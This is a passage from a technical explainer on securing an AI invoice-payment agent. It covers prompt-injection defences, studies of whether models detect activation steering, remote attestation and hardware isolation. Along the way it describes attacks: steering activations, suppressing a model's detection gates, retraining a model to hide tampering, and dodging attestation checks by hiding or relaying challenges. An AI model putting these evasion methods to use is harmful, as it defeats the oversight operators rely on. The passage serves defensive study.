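The baseline in the SPA rows is an agent that already plans first, so those rows exclude any drop in score from planning first. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 3.2 points more than CaMeL on each agent did, but by less than one point more for the two strongest models.

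Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss in completed tasks to keep shrinking as models get better at writing plans, but the evidence is mixed. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* reports that CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and therefore tests CaMeL with GPT-5 instead.

Some work can't be planned in advance, however good the model is. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault may not know which file to open until it has read the previous one. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but achieved only 31.0% utility, almost all of it on the four AgentDojo applications. For three other agents, which handled GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks, CaMeL completed no tasks because the planner couldn't work out the full data flow beforehand.

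Whether the loss is worthwhile depends partly on how well the model resists injections by itself. CaMeL reduced successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 already resisted every attack in that benchmark, so the company would complete fewer tasks in exchange for protection against attacks outside the benchmark. That may still be sensible for an agent that can move money. The invoice agent is also a relatively good candidate for a fixed plan, since paying known suppliers follows the same steps every month. The company could leave unusual invoices to a person.

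## Can a language model sense tampering with its internal activity?

An attacker who controls the inference software could redirect the invoice agent by changing the model's activations (its intermediate numbers) while it computes a reply. This adds no text for a detector to find. Several research groups have tested whether a model can detect and report such a change.

### Steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in dozens of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from the list and adds them to the existing ones. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

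Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents one such direction. Researchers usually make one by recording the activations for text that involves a concept and subtracting the activations for text that doesn't. If h is the list at one layer, v is the vector and α is the chosen strength, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv.

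A model steered with a vector for "bread" tends to talk about bread. Other vectors change what a model will do, so an attacker might look for one that makes the invoice agent approve payments more readily.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering to test Anthropic's Claude models. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

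1. Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "bread" by asking the model to "Tell me about bread", recording the activations just before the reply, and subtracting the average for other words.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's neural network and would do so in half of the trials.
3. In the injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the reply. A layer about two-thirds of the way through the model worked best.
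4. The prompt asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

A steered model tends to mention the injected concept whether or not it detects the injection, and it could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. In one trial, the model first denied any injection, then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported the thought. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, when the reply contained no clue and the report had to depend on something inside the model. The model also had to name the right concept and stay coherent.

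At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, although that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Both Opus models are several releases old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

The injection has to be the right strength for the model to detect it. The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its replies or made them unreadable. The injected vectors didn't make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions with the answer "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the detections.

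The prompt also warned the model about injections, which an attacker wouldn't do. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 42% of injection trials and 20% of normal ones. Only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### A signal that fades before the answer

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could detect an injection after it had ended. The researchers steered layers 21 to 42 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, while it processed a first exchange with fixed wording. They then stopped steering and asked the model about the injection. By then, only the model's cache could still carry any sign of it. The cache stores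 some intermediate results for each token, which the model uses when it processes later text.

They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". With a plain question, the probability was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. It rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

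The model's intermediate layers contained a much stronger signal than its answers to the plain question did. The logit lens technique converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. An observer that reads layers 58 to 62 directly might therefore detect tampering even when the model answers "no".

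The prompt had large and unpredictable effects on accuracy. Across 24 combinations of question and document, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 84%. The highest score came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", with meaningless filler text in place of the document. On Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A company would have to test its prompt on its own model, and retest after changing either.

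### An odd prompt or an odd internal state?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, consider an explanation they call probability matching, which doesn't require the model to have any access to its own activations. A "bread" vector makes the model expect text about bread, so a conversation about thought injection looks out of place. The model could infer from this mismatch that someone has interfered with it.

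To test this, they steered two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with vectors for 821 concepts. They asked each model whether anyone had tampered either with it or with a fictional second model whose conversation it had just read. The second model's only reply was "Ok.", which gave no evidence of tampering. Steered models still often claimed that the second model had been tampered with, while unsteered models never did. When the injection was at a late layer, Qwen sometimes claimed tampering more often for the second model than for itself. This supports probability matching, though it could also mean that steering makes a model more likely to answer yes to this kind of question.

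At earlier layers, however, Qwen reported injections in itself up to 51 percentage points more often than in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its internal state. They lost confidence after noticing that the prompt about the other model was much longer. Long prompts about Qwen itself produced similarly low reporting rates. With a short prompt about another model, the rate rose considerably but often remained below the rate for Qwen itself, so some evidence for direct access remains.

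Two other results count against the simpler explanations. Unsteered models never reported an injection in themselves when the text contained an out-of-place concept, so a mismatch in the prompt is not enough to produce these reports. The researchers also asked, in the same set-up, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Steered Qwen said yes in up to 16% of trials, compared with 30% to 60% when asked about thoughts injected into itself. A general readiness to agree therefore seems to explain some of the reports but not most of them.

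A model may detect an injection without identifying what was injected. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones often came later. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model detects only that something is unusual, and that continued steering later pushes it towards the right word.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more specific information inside their smaller Qwen model. An intermediate layer indicated the correct concept out of nine 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". They accept that this information may persist without the model recognising it as a sign of tampering.

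The more serious problem for an observer is that a model may raise the same alarm for unusual text as for tampering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt alone, with no injection into the model's activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. In the invoice agent, a strangely written invoice might set off the same alarm as tampering with the inference software.

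Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that their model couldn't distinguish one kind of tampering from another. With the informative document, accuracy was 70% when the researchers correctly described the injection in the prompt and 84% when they falsely wrote that they had fine-tuned the model's weights (adjusted them by further training).

### Gates that answer "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reaches its answer. They found that two groups of features matter. Features are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of input.

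"Gate" features push the model to answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", which are mostly in earlier layers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each responds to certain directions, so different concepts affect the same gates through different carriers. If the carriers suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection instead of giving its default "no".

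To check this, the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal values during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injection trial into a normal one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered with the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the other. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. If detection only required a vector to point towards "yes", a vector and its exact opposite could never both trigger it, so the mechanism is more complicated.

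The ability seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of normal trials, about as often as in injection trials. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Training also seems to make models deny unusual internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations, which raised detection on new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

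The rise in false alarms matters because tampering is presumably rare. If one check in a hundred followed a real injection, only about 8% of alarms would be genuine with Gemma's refusal direction removed. About a third would be genuine with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model given the informative document, even though that set-up detects fewer injections.

### Training a model to detect steering

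In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when a vector had been injected into their internal activity. The training used vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths, along with normal runs and random vectors for which the correct answer was "no". On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and correctly named 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

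A simple statistical model explains why a network can learn this. Suppose that the activations normally vary around an average in a bell-shaped distribution, and let Σ be the table that records how much each number varies and how they vary together. For a known vector v and strength α, the best possible detector has a signal-to-noise ratio of

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

With a single number instead of thousands, this is the size of the push divided by the normal spread. A push is easier to detect if it is large or in a direction in which the activations rarely vary.

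The formula predicts that detection improves rapidly once the push is strong enough. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. An attacker could stay below that threshold, although a weaker push would probably have less effect on the agent.

An attacker could also choose a direction unlike those of the vectors the model was trained on. Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared vectors of equal size made by different methods. Their trained Gemma model detected between 64% and 96% of those that pointed in a similar direction to its training vectors, but no more than 9% of those made by three methods, including principal component analysis, whose vectors pointed elsewhere. Such vectors may still be useful to an attacker. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made theirs with a version of principal component analysis and confirmed that the vectors steered their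 model towards the intended concepts.

### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models trained to detect steering also resist it. They used 150 factual questions and vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the push succeeded before and after detection training, averaged over six steering strengths.

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before | Steered to the wrong answer, after |
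|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after training. Part of the increase arose because the original models broke down under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer more often.

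Training also weakened the models' refusals. Without steering, the original Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests, and the trained version complied with 23%. When both were steered with a vector that encouraged compliance, the trained version complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength tested.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the model computes its report separately from its answer, so detecting the steering doesn't cancel it. Something else has to act on the report. In the invoice agent, the framework could hold all payments when the model reports steering, if the attacker doesn't control the framework.

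Detection training can also make the model worse at other tasks. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training changes at 90% strength raised the score to 33.2% and kept detection high. The company couldn't avoid this loss by using a separately trained copy of the model for detection, because the copy wouldn't have the altered activations.

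### The same access can change the report

The experimenters altered only the model's activations, so the model received their question as written and they received its reply unchanged. An attacker with the same access could change the reply from "yes" to "no" before anyone read it, making the report as worthless as one from any other captured observer.

An attacker could also suppress detection inside the model instead of altering its reply. Macar and colleagues reduced detection by about three-quarters by resetting the gates. They did this to understand the mechanism, but someone who can write to the activations could do the same to hide an attack. An attacker with a private copy of the model could also try many vectors until one redirected the agent without the model reporting it.

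The experiments are more relevant to an attacker with narrower access, who could corrupt the cache for part of a conversation but not the inference software or any later activations. That attacker would be in much the same position as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and a later question might expose the tampering. But the evidence comes mainly from vectors for single concepts such as "bread", which don't determine an agent's next action. Fonseca Rivera and Africa acknowledge that an attacker's vectors may be designed to produce particular behaviour and may differ systematically from those in their training set.

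### Changed weights and replaced replies

None of these experiments tested whether a model notices changes to its weights or inference code. The prompt about fine-tuned weights in *Latent Introspection* was false, since the researchers had changed only activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa list awareness of weight changes as a possible ability, but they cite evidence only for detecting steering and replies that someone else has partly written.

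The closest evidence on changes to weights comes from earlier work that Lindsey summarises. Researchers fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. So a model can sometimes report a tendency that fine-tuning gave it. But to report that someone had changed it, a model would presumably need some record of how it behaved before.

Changing a model's weights can also change its report, because the same weights produce it. Macar and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo on 5,000 preference pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Afterwards, the model reported injections more often in trials without one than in trials with one. An attacker who can retrain a model could therefore probably train it not to report tampering.

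Lindsey ran the closest test to an attack on inference code by replacing part of a model's output. The model had to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked afterward whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. A model might similarly disown a payment request that hijacked inference software had written in its name, if the attacker let its later replies through.

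Lindsey also made Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it had meant to say the forced word, "bread", by adding a "bread" vector to the activations for the earlier sentence. The model sometimes invented a reason for saying it. Adding the vector only after the forced reply didn't have this effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its stored activations from before the reply. An attacker who could change those activations as well as replace the reply might get the invoice agent to confirm that it had intended the payment.

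## Can an outside verifier tell what code a machine is running?

A captured observer can report "normal" whatever has happened. The company can get better evidence by setting the machine a calculation that only unmodified software should be able to complete correctly. This is remote attestation, in which a verifier on another machine tries to establish the state of one that may be compromised. In *Things, Trouble, Trust*, Abera, Asokan and colleagues describe methods ranging from fairly heavy ones based on secure hardware to light ones that need only software.

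A verifier can ask the machine for a hash of its code and compare it with a hash of the verifier's own copy, but an attacker can save the correct hash before changing the code. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, a random number that the machine must include in the calculation, which makes saved hashes useless. The attacker can still keep a clean copy of the code elsewhere in memory and calculate the hash from that. To counter this, the verifier can time the calculation closely enough to detect the delay from using the clean copy, or it can rely on hardware that measures the code and signs the result with a key that software can't read.

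### A random challenge and a time limit

SWATT, a 2004 design by Arvind Seshadri and colleagues for small embedded devices, has the verifier time the device's response. The device reads its memory in an order that depends on the nonce and adds each value to a running checksum. An attacker who has changed some of the memory must redirect reads of the changed locations to saved copies of the original values. The attacker can't predict which reads will hit those locations, so the forged program has to check the address at every read.

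A random series of reads can miss some memory locations, so the verifier has to request enough reads to make this unlikely. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) extended the method to ordinary PCs and gave a bound. If the memory has w words and the program makes k·w·ln w random reads, the chance that it misses at least one word is at most w^(1−k). For 1,000 words and k = 2, the program makes about 13,800 reads, and the chance of missing a word is at most one in 1,000.

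The time limit works because small delays add up. Suppose the checksum has 10 million steps and takes 100 milliseconds on an honest machine, and that tampering adds 1 nanosecond to each step. The forged answer then takes an extra

10,000,000 × 1 ns = 10 ms.

If network delays vary by no more than 1 millisecond, the verifier can set a deadline of 102 milliseconds plus the usual travel time, which only honest answers will meet. With only 500,000 steps, the tampering would add half a millisecond, which the verifier couldn't distinguish from ordinary network delay.

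In general, let f be the processor's speed in cycles per second, o the extra cycles that tampering adds to each step, and a the most time the attacker could save elsewhere. The number of steps n must satisfy

n > f·a / o.

The fastest attack that Seshadri and colleagues found added 0.6 cycles per step on a 2.8 GHz processor. They estimated that an attacker could save at most 0.2516 milliseconds by using an unusually fast network connection and loading the code into the processor's cache beforehand. The attack's added delay exceeds that saving after about 1.17 million steps. They chose 1.25 million, then doubled it to reduce false alarms.

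The researchers tested the system for two hours at each of two places on a local network. The verifier caught every forged answer. At one place, it also rejected 5 of 60 honest answers because the network was slower than the researchers had assumed.

### Using the checksum to start an observer

Pioneer's checksum covers only a small block of code, but the verifier can build on it:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts its clock.
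2. The block calculates a checksum of its own code and returns it.
3. If the answer is correct and on time, the verifier concludes that the block is intact and has the processor to itself.
4. The block hashes a larger program, mixing in the nonce, sends the hash to the verifier, and runs the program.

The larger program can be an observer. Seshadri and colleagues used one that hashes the code and fixed data of the Linux kernel, and it detected every publicly known rootkit for that version of Linux. This improves on self-checking programs that an attacker can silence, because another machine verifies the observer. However, the observer has to be self-contained and run with interrupts turned off. Everything else stops while it runs, so it can't watch the invoice agent continuously.

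The checksum also has to show how the code is running. At each step, it mixes in the address of the next jump and the processor's status flags, which record whether interrupts are off. Part of the checksum is kept on the stack where the processor saves its state during an interrupt, so an interrupt overwrites that part and makes the result wrong. The calculation alternates addition with bitwise exclusive-or. Because the result depends on the order of these operations, an attacker can't speed up the calculation by computing parts of it in parallel.

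### Where the timing argument breaks down

Pioneer's guarantee requires the verifier to know the exact processor model, clock speed and memory speed. The machine must have a single processor that nobody has sped up, and it must be unable to contact any other computer during the check. The checksum code must also be close to the fastest possible, or an attacker could write a faster version and use the time saved to forge the checksum. Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that their code was. They found places where adding instructions that do nothing didn't slow the program, and an attacker could put useful instructions there.

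Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) complained that designers of such schemes had "only vaguely discussed" their assumptions, which limited confidence in their claims. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked SWATT and a related scheme on commercial sensors by reusing code and by compressing the original code. Some of SWATT's designers disputed the findings. Kovah and colleagues think the compression attack can be detected because it changes the timing. They did change their own checksum to include return addresses, partly in response to the code-reuse attack.

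Their experiments at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, tested the method in an ordinary office network, on 31 identical desktop computers ten network links away from the verifier. Forging the checksum took only 1.7% longer on average than computing it honestly, yet the verifier could clearly separate forged answers from honest ones. It could also use time limits measured on one computer for all the others. No honest computer fell outside those limits more than twice in a row, so an alarm that required three late answers in a row would have produced no false alarms in that data. Each check locked the computer for about a tenth of a second. Checking every two minutes had no noticeable effect on performance, while checking every two seconds reduced processor speed by 4.8%.

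The method did much worse when a compromised machine could pass the challenge to another. Passing it to a clean computer of the same speed added about 1.5 milliseconds. But a laptop that normally took 128.3 milliseconds returned an answer in 111.3 milliseconds by passing the challenge to a faster desktop. An attacker could wait another 17 milliseconds and answer on time. To prevent this, Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the machine directly to the verifier by cable. Kovah and colleagues suggest watching the network, since a machine computing its checksum should not be sending messages to other machines.

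They also tried timing the checksum with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the computer's motherboard, so that network delays would no longer matter. Chips of the same model gave different timings, so every computer needed its own baseline. The check took about 1.3 seconds instead of 0.1, and the chip's clock was too coarse to detect help from a computer of the same speed.

A more basic problem is that an attacker can hide during the check and return afterwards. According to Kovah and colleagues, the attacker must know when the check is about to start, have somewhere unchecked to hide, and be able to reinstall the changes soon after it ends. They built such an attack on Windows, in which the hostile code restores the original instructions just before the checksum runs and uses the operating system's scheduler to run itself again once the check is over. The verifier receives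 a correct answer every time. They propose running overlapping checks on several processor cores in random order, so that the attacker can't tell when the last one will finish, but they had not yet built this.

### A root of trust without secrets

Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo addressed the missing proof of optimality in 2019. They replaced the hand-tuned checksum with a polynomial, for which mathematicians can calculate the least possible work. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, describe the scheme and the first working system based on it. The device calculates

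H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) · xⁱ mod p, for i from 0 to d.

Here vᵢ is the word at position i in memory, ⊕ is exclusive-or, and p is a large prime number. The verifier randomly chooses x and k other numbers that determine every sᵢ. Gligor and Woo proved that, in an abstract model of a computer, any program that returns the correct answer needs at least k + 22 words of memory and (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, except with a probability of at most 3/p. This bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

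Doku and Dinda's prototype runs on a small Arm computer. It first restores the device's memory to a known good state, then calculates the polynomial over all 192 kilobytes of its fast on-chip memory 500 times in random order, and the whole check takes 9.6 seconds. Because the check fills that memory, hostile code has to swap places with legitimate contents held in slower memory on every pass. Swapping a single word to main memory on each pass added about 4 milliseconds, and the fastest alternative added about 1 millisecond. The times of runs without hostile code had a standard deviation of only 0.185 milliseconds.

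None of the three statistical rules missed an attack in 50 runs of each kind, but 50 runs can't rule out a true miss rate of about 6%. Most combinations of rule and attack also produced no false alarms, which is odd because one rule is defined to flag the most extreme 5% of honest runs. The measured difference in timing is clear, but the false-alarm rate needs a better test.

The scheme needs no secret key, but it does rely on a trusted setup. A small computer outside the device has to time the answers over a direct link that the attacker can't reach. The device's clock speed must be fixed, and its peripherals must be unable to write to memory after the check. The owner also needs a clean device to record normal timings. Doku and Dinda use "unconditional" to mean that they assume no limit on the attacker's computing power. Their proof applies to the abstract model, so the evidence for a real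 processor is again a set of timing tests.

Large memories are also slow to check. One pass over 4 gigabytes took about 28 minutes. Doku and Dinda suggest that the verifier first confirm the code in on-chip memory. That code can then hash the saved good state in main memory and erase everything unused.

### Timing a GPU

The invoice agent's model probably runs on a graphics processor (GPU). A check of the main processor doesn't cover the GPU's own memory or the programs it runs. SAGE, a 2023 design by Andrei Ivanov and colleagues, applies timed attestation to Nvidia's A100 GPU. The verifier runs inside a hardware-protected part of the host computer's main processor, so the challenge travels only a short distance and the timing varies little.

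Because a GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, the checksum has to keep the whole GPU busy, or the attacker could use the idle parts to forge the answer. If the GPU passes, the verified code and the verifier establish a shared key to protect the programs and data sent afterward. The company could then confirm that the intended inference software and weights had reached a GPU that no hostile code controlled at the time.

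SAGE depends on the usual timing assumptions and on the protected part of the host being sound. It also ties the checksum to a particular GPU design, so a new generation would need new tuning and tests. Kovah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary processors and thought chip manufacturers should help write one reference checksum for each design.

### Hashes taken at startup

Hardware-based attestation avoids the stopwatch. When a computer with a TPM starts, a small piece of code that software can't normally change hashes the next program in the startup sequence before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on, through the boot loader and the operating system to the agent's own software if the company has set it up that way. Each program sends its hash, m, to the chip, which updates a register r by the rule

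r_new = H(r_old ‖ m),

where ‖ means that the chip joins the two values before hashing them. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice.

Suppose the attacker has replaced the boot loader. The previous program in the boot sequence sends the hostile loader's hash to the chip before starting it. The loader can then add the hashes of a clean operating system, but the register will still differ from the expected value. To correct it, the attacker would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which nobody knows how to do for a sound hash function. Restarting the computer clears the register, but also restarts the measurements from the beginning.

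To check the computer, the verifier sends a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with the register, using a private key that never leaves the chip. This is safer than having a chip sign whatever the observer sends, because the attacker can't choose the contents of the register. The signature also identifies the chip, so a clean computer can't answer for a compromised one, provided the company has recorded which chip is in which computer.

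The verifier needs an up-to-date list of acceptable hash values, which change with every software update. The hash function also has to remain secure. Seshadri and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that the chips of the time used SHA-1, in which researchers had just found weaknesses. An attacker might use these to prepare a harmless program and a hostile one with the same hash. Replacing the function meant replacing the hardware. Newer chips support stronger functions.

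### A correct hash and a later hijack

Suppose the invoice agent's computer starts at 8:00 with the right software. At 10:00, an overlong invoice overflows a buffer and the attacker takes over. At 10:05, the verifier asks for a report. The chip signs a fresh nonce with a genuine key, and the register holds the expected value because no new program has started since 8:00. The report is correct, but it describes the software the computer loaded at 8:00, so it doesn't reveal the attack.

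A correct report is equally likely whether or not a hijack has happened since startup, so it shouldn't change the company's estimate of that risk. It also can't show whether an attacker has altered the model weights in memory since the computer loaded and hashed them.

Hashing the code again at 10:05 would help in some cases. Seshadri and colleagues present measuring the currently running software as an advantage of their method. But after a code-reuse attack, even a flawless hash of the running code would match the expected value.

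### Reporting the path taken

Control-flow attestation reports which path the program took. C-FLAT, a 2016 design by Tigist Abera and colleagues, was the first to do this for small embedded devices. A tool rewrites the program so that every jump, call and return also notifies a recorder, which runs in a part of the processor that the program can't write to. If bᵢ identifies the block of code that the program reaches at step i, the recorder calculates

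hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ bᵢ).

At the end of a run, the device signs the final hash and the verifier's nonce. The verifier compares the hash with the hashes of the paths it considers valid.

This catches attacks that control-flow integrity (CFI) permits, such as the swapped comparison function and the skipped second sort in Abadi and colleagues' sorting program. The recorder would hash a path that uses `gt` on the first list, or one that calls `sort` only once. The program never takes either path when it works properly, so neither hash would match.

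The method can also reveal some data-only attacks. C-FLAT's designers tested it on the software of a syringe pump, where the number of times a loop runs determines how much liquid the pump delivers. An attacker who overwrites the dose in memory changes no code pointers, but the loop runs the wrong number of times. But in the invoice agent, a payment of £9,000 would probably follow the same path as one of £900, so the record would look the same.

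### The cost and the number of valid paths

In C-FLAT, the processor must switch into its protected mode and back for every transfer it records. That takes far longer than the few instructions of a CFI check, and the slowdown grows with the number of transfers. LO-FAT, from 2017, moved the recorder into extra hardware that works alongside the processor. LiteHAX, from 2018, also recorded the flow of data, but both designs required new chips.

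The verifier's work can be harder than the recorder's. A program with 20 yes-or-no branches in a row may have 2²⁰ paths, just over a million. Sorting ten different numbers can produce even more, because they can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and a program that sorts by comparing pairs must get a different series of results for each order, which usually means a different path. C-FLAT reduces the number of hashes by treating each loop separately, recording the distinct paths through it and how often the program took each one. This helps with simple loops but doesn't give the verifier a complete list of valid paths through a large program.

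Another approach is for the machine to send the verifier the full list of transfers. The verifier can then follow the list through the control-flow graph and check that each function returns to its caller, without needing every valid path in advance. But a processor core that makes 100 million transfers a second would produce 400 megabytes of data a second at four bytes per transfer. Even with the full list, the verifier can establish only that the path was possible. It also needs the program's inputs to check whether the path was the right one.

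Work from 2025 has focused on these overheads. ENOLA uses the authentication instructions in newer Arm microcontrollers to calculate a more compact record, and RAP-Track uses the debug tracing hardware already in some of these chips. Microcontrollers still suit the method best because they run small programs with few tasks. Some also control machinery that can't pause for a check. Surminski describes RealSWATT, the first software-based attestation scheme for devices with such strict timing, although it checks the device's code rather than its execution path.

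For an AI agent, a record of the processor's jumps would be enormous and mostly uninformative, because it would describe the Python interpreter and omit the work on the GPU. A record of the agent's own steps would be much smaller. If a fixed plan allows the invoice agent only to read an invoice, look up the supplier, and either schedule a payment or stop, the verifier can compare the record for each invoice against two valid paths. A recorder could add each tool call to a chain of hashes, using C-FLAT's method, and sign the result.

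That recorder has to capture the tool calls that actually happen, so it belongs where the tools run and not in the framework, which an attacker may have hijacked. The attacker also must not be able to write to the recorder or use its key. The company should treat a missing report as an alarm, because an attacker who has hijacked a machine can always stop it from reporting.

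## How does hardware isolation protect an observer?

After a hijack, an observer is trustworthy only if the hijacked code can't write to it. The processor can enforce this because it checks every memory access as it happens. But software sets the permissions that the processor enforces, so the observer is only as safe as that software.

### Privilege levels and write-protected pages

The processor divides memory into pages, usually four kilobytes each. A page table records whether the running program may read, write or execute each page. The kernel can change the page table because it runs in kernel mode, but ordinary programs run in user mode and can't.

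The kernel gives the invoice agent and its observer separate page tables, so a hijacked agent can't address the observer's memory. The company should also run the two under different user accounts, so the agent can't stop or debug the observer. The observer is then protected from an attacker who controls the agent's inputs, data and code.

This protection relies on the whole kernel. *SoK*, by Jain, Baig and colleagues, counted 12 million lines of code in a 2014 Linux kernel and 903 publicly reported Linux vulnerabilities over the previous eight years.

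Moving the observer into the kernel gives it only limited protection, because the kernel can also be modified. Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, point out that many operating systems let an administrator change kernel memory, for example by loading a module, and that turning these features off breaks some programs. The kernel can mark its code as read-only, but any code in kernel mode can remove the mark. Garfinkel and Rosenblum consider such marks useful for catching faulty code but "relatively useless" against malicious code in the kernel.

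### A hypervisor that guards kernel code

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2007), in *SecVisor*, concluded that whatever protects the kernel must run at a higher privilege level than the kernel itself. SecVisor is a small hypervisor that keeps a second page table, which the kernel can't change. When the two tables differ, the stricter permission applies. The second table allows the following:

| Memory | While a user program runs | While the kernel runs |
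|---|---|---|
| User programs | Read, write, execute | Read, write |
| Approved kernel code | Read | Read, execute |
| Kernel data | Read, write | Read, write |

Suppose an attacker overflows a buffer in the kernel, places instructions in the kernel's data, and points a return address at them. When the kernel returns, the processor raises an exception because the page isn't executable, and SecVisor shuts the kernel down. The same happens if the return address points to instructions that the attacker prepared in a user program.

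SecVisor also controls the switches between the two modes. Every entry into the kernel must lead to approved code. Every exit must lower the processor's privilege level, because otherwise a user program could run with the kernel's powers. Devices such as network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, so SecVisor uses a separate hardware unit to block them from writing to approved code. In the prototype, code counts as approved if its hash is on a list.

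This protects the kernel's code, including any observer built into it, from an attacker who controls everything except the processor, the memory controller and the memory chips. The company still has to trust those parts, SecVisor itself, and firmware that runs at an even higher privilege level. SecVisor comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify, since the part that stays running is only 1,112 or 1,739 lines of code, depending on the version.

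The prototype was slow when programs used the kernel often. A round trip from a user program to the kernel and back took 25.6 microseconds instead of 0.10. Programs that mostly did calculations slowed down much less. The researchers had to maintain the second page table in software because suitable processors weren't yet available. Processors now support a second page table directly, and Windows offers a similar protection called memory integrity.

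SecVisor doesn't control the order in which approved code runs. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that code-reuse and data-only attacks on the kernel remain possible, and suggest adding control-flow integrity (CFI) against code reuse. An observer inside the kernel is also vulnerable because its model of normal activity is kernel data, which other kernel code can overwrite. For example, an attacker could add a new account to the observer's list of suppliers without changing the observer's instructions.

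### Watching a virtual machine from below

The observer can avoid sharing a kernel with the agent if the agent runs in a virtual machine (the "guest"), a simulated computer with its own operating system. In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum built Livewire, an observer that watches a guest from outside through the hypervisor, the software that runs the guest. They wanted it to see nearly as much as an observer on the watched machine without being as easy to attack. Placing the observer elsewhere on the network would also have made it harder to attack, but it would have seen only network messages.

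Livewire depends on three properties of a hypervisor:

- Isolation: software in the guest can't change the hypervisor or anything outside the guest.
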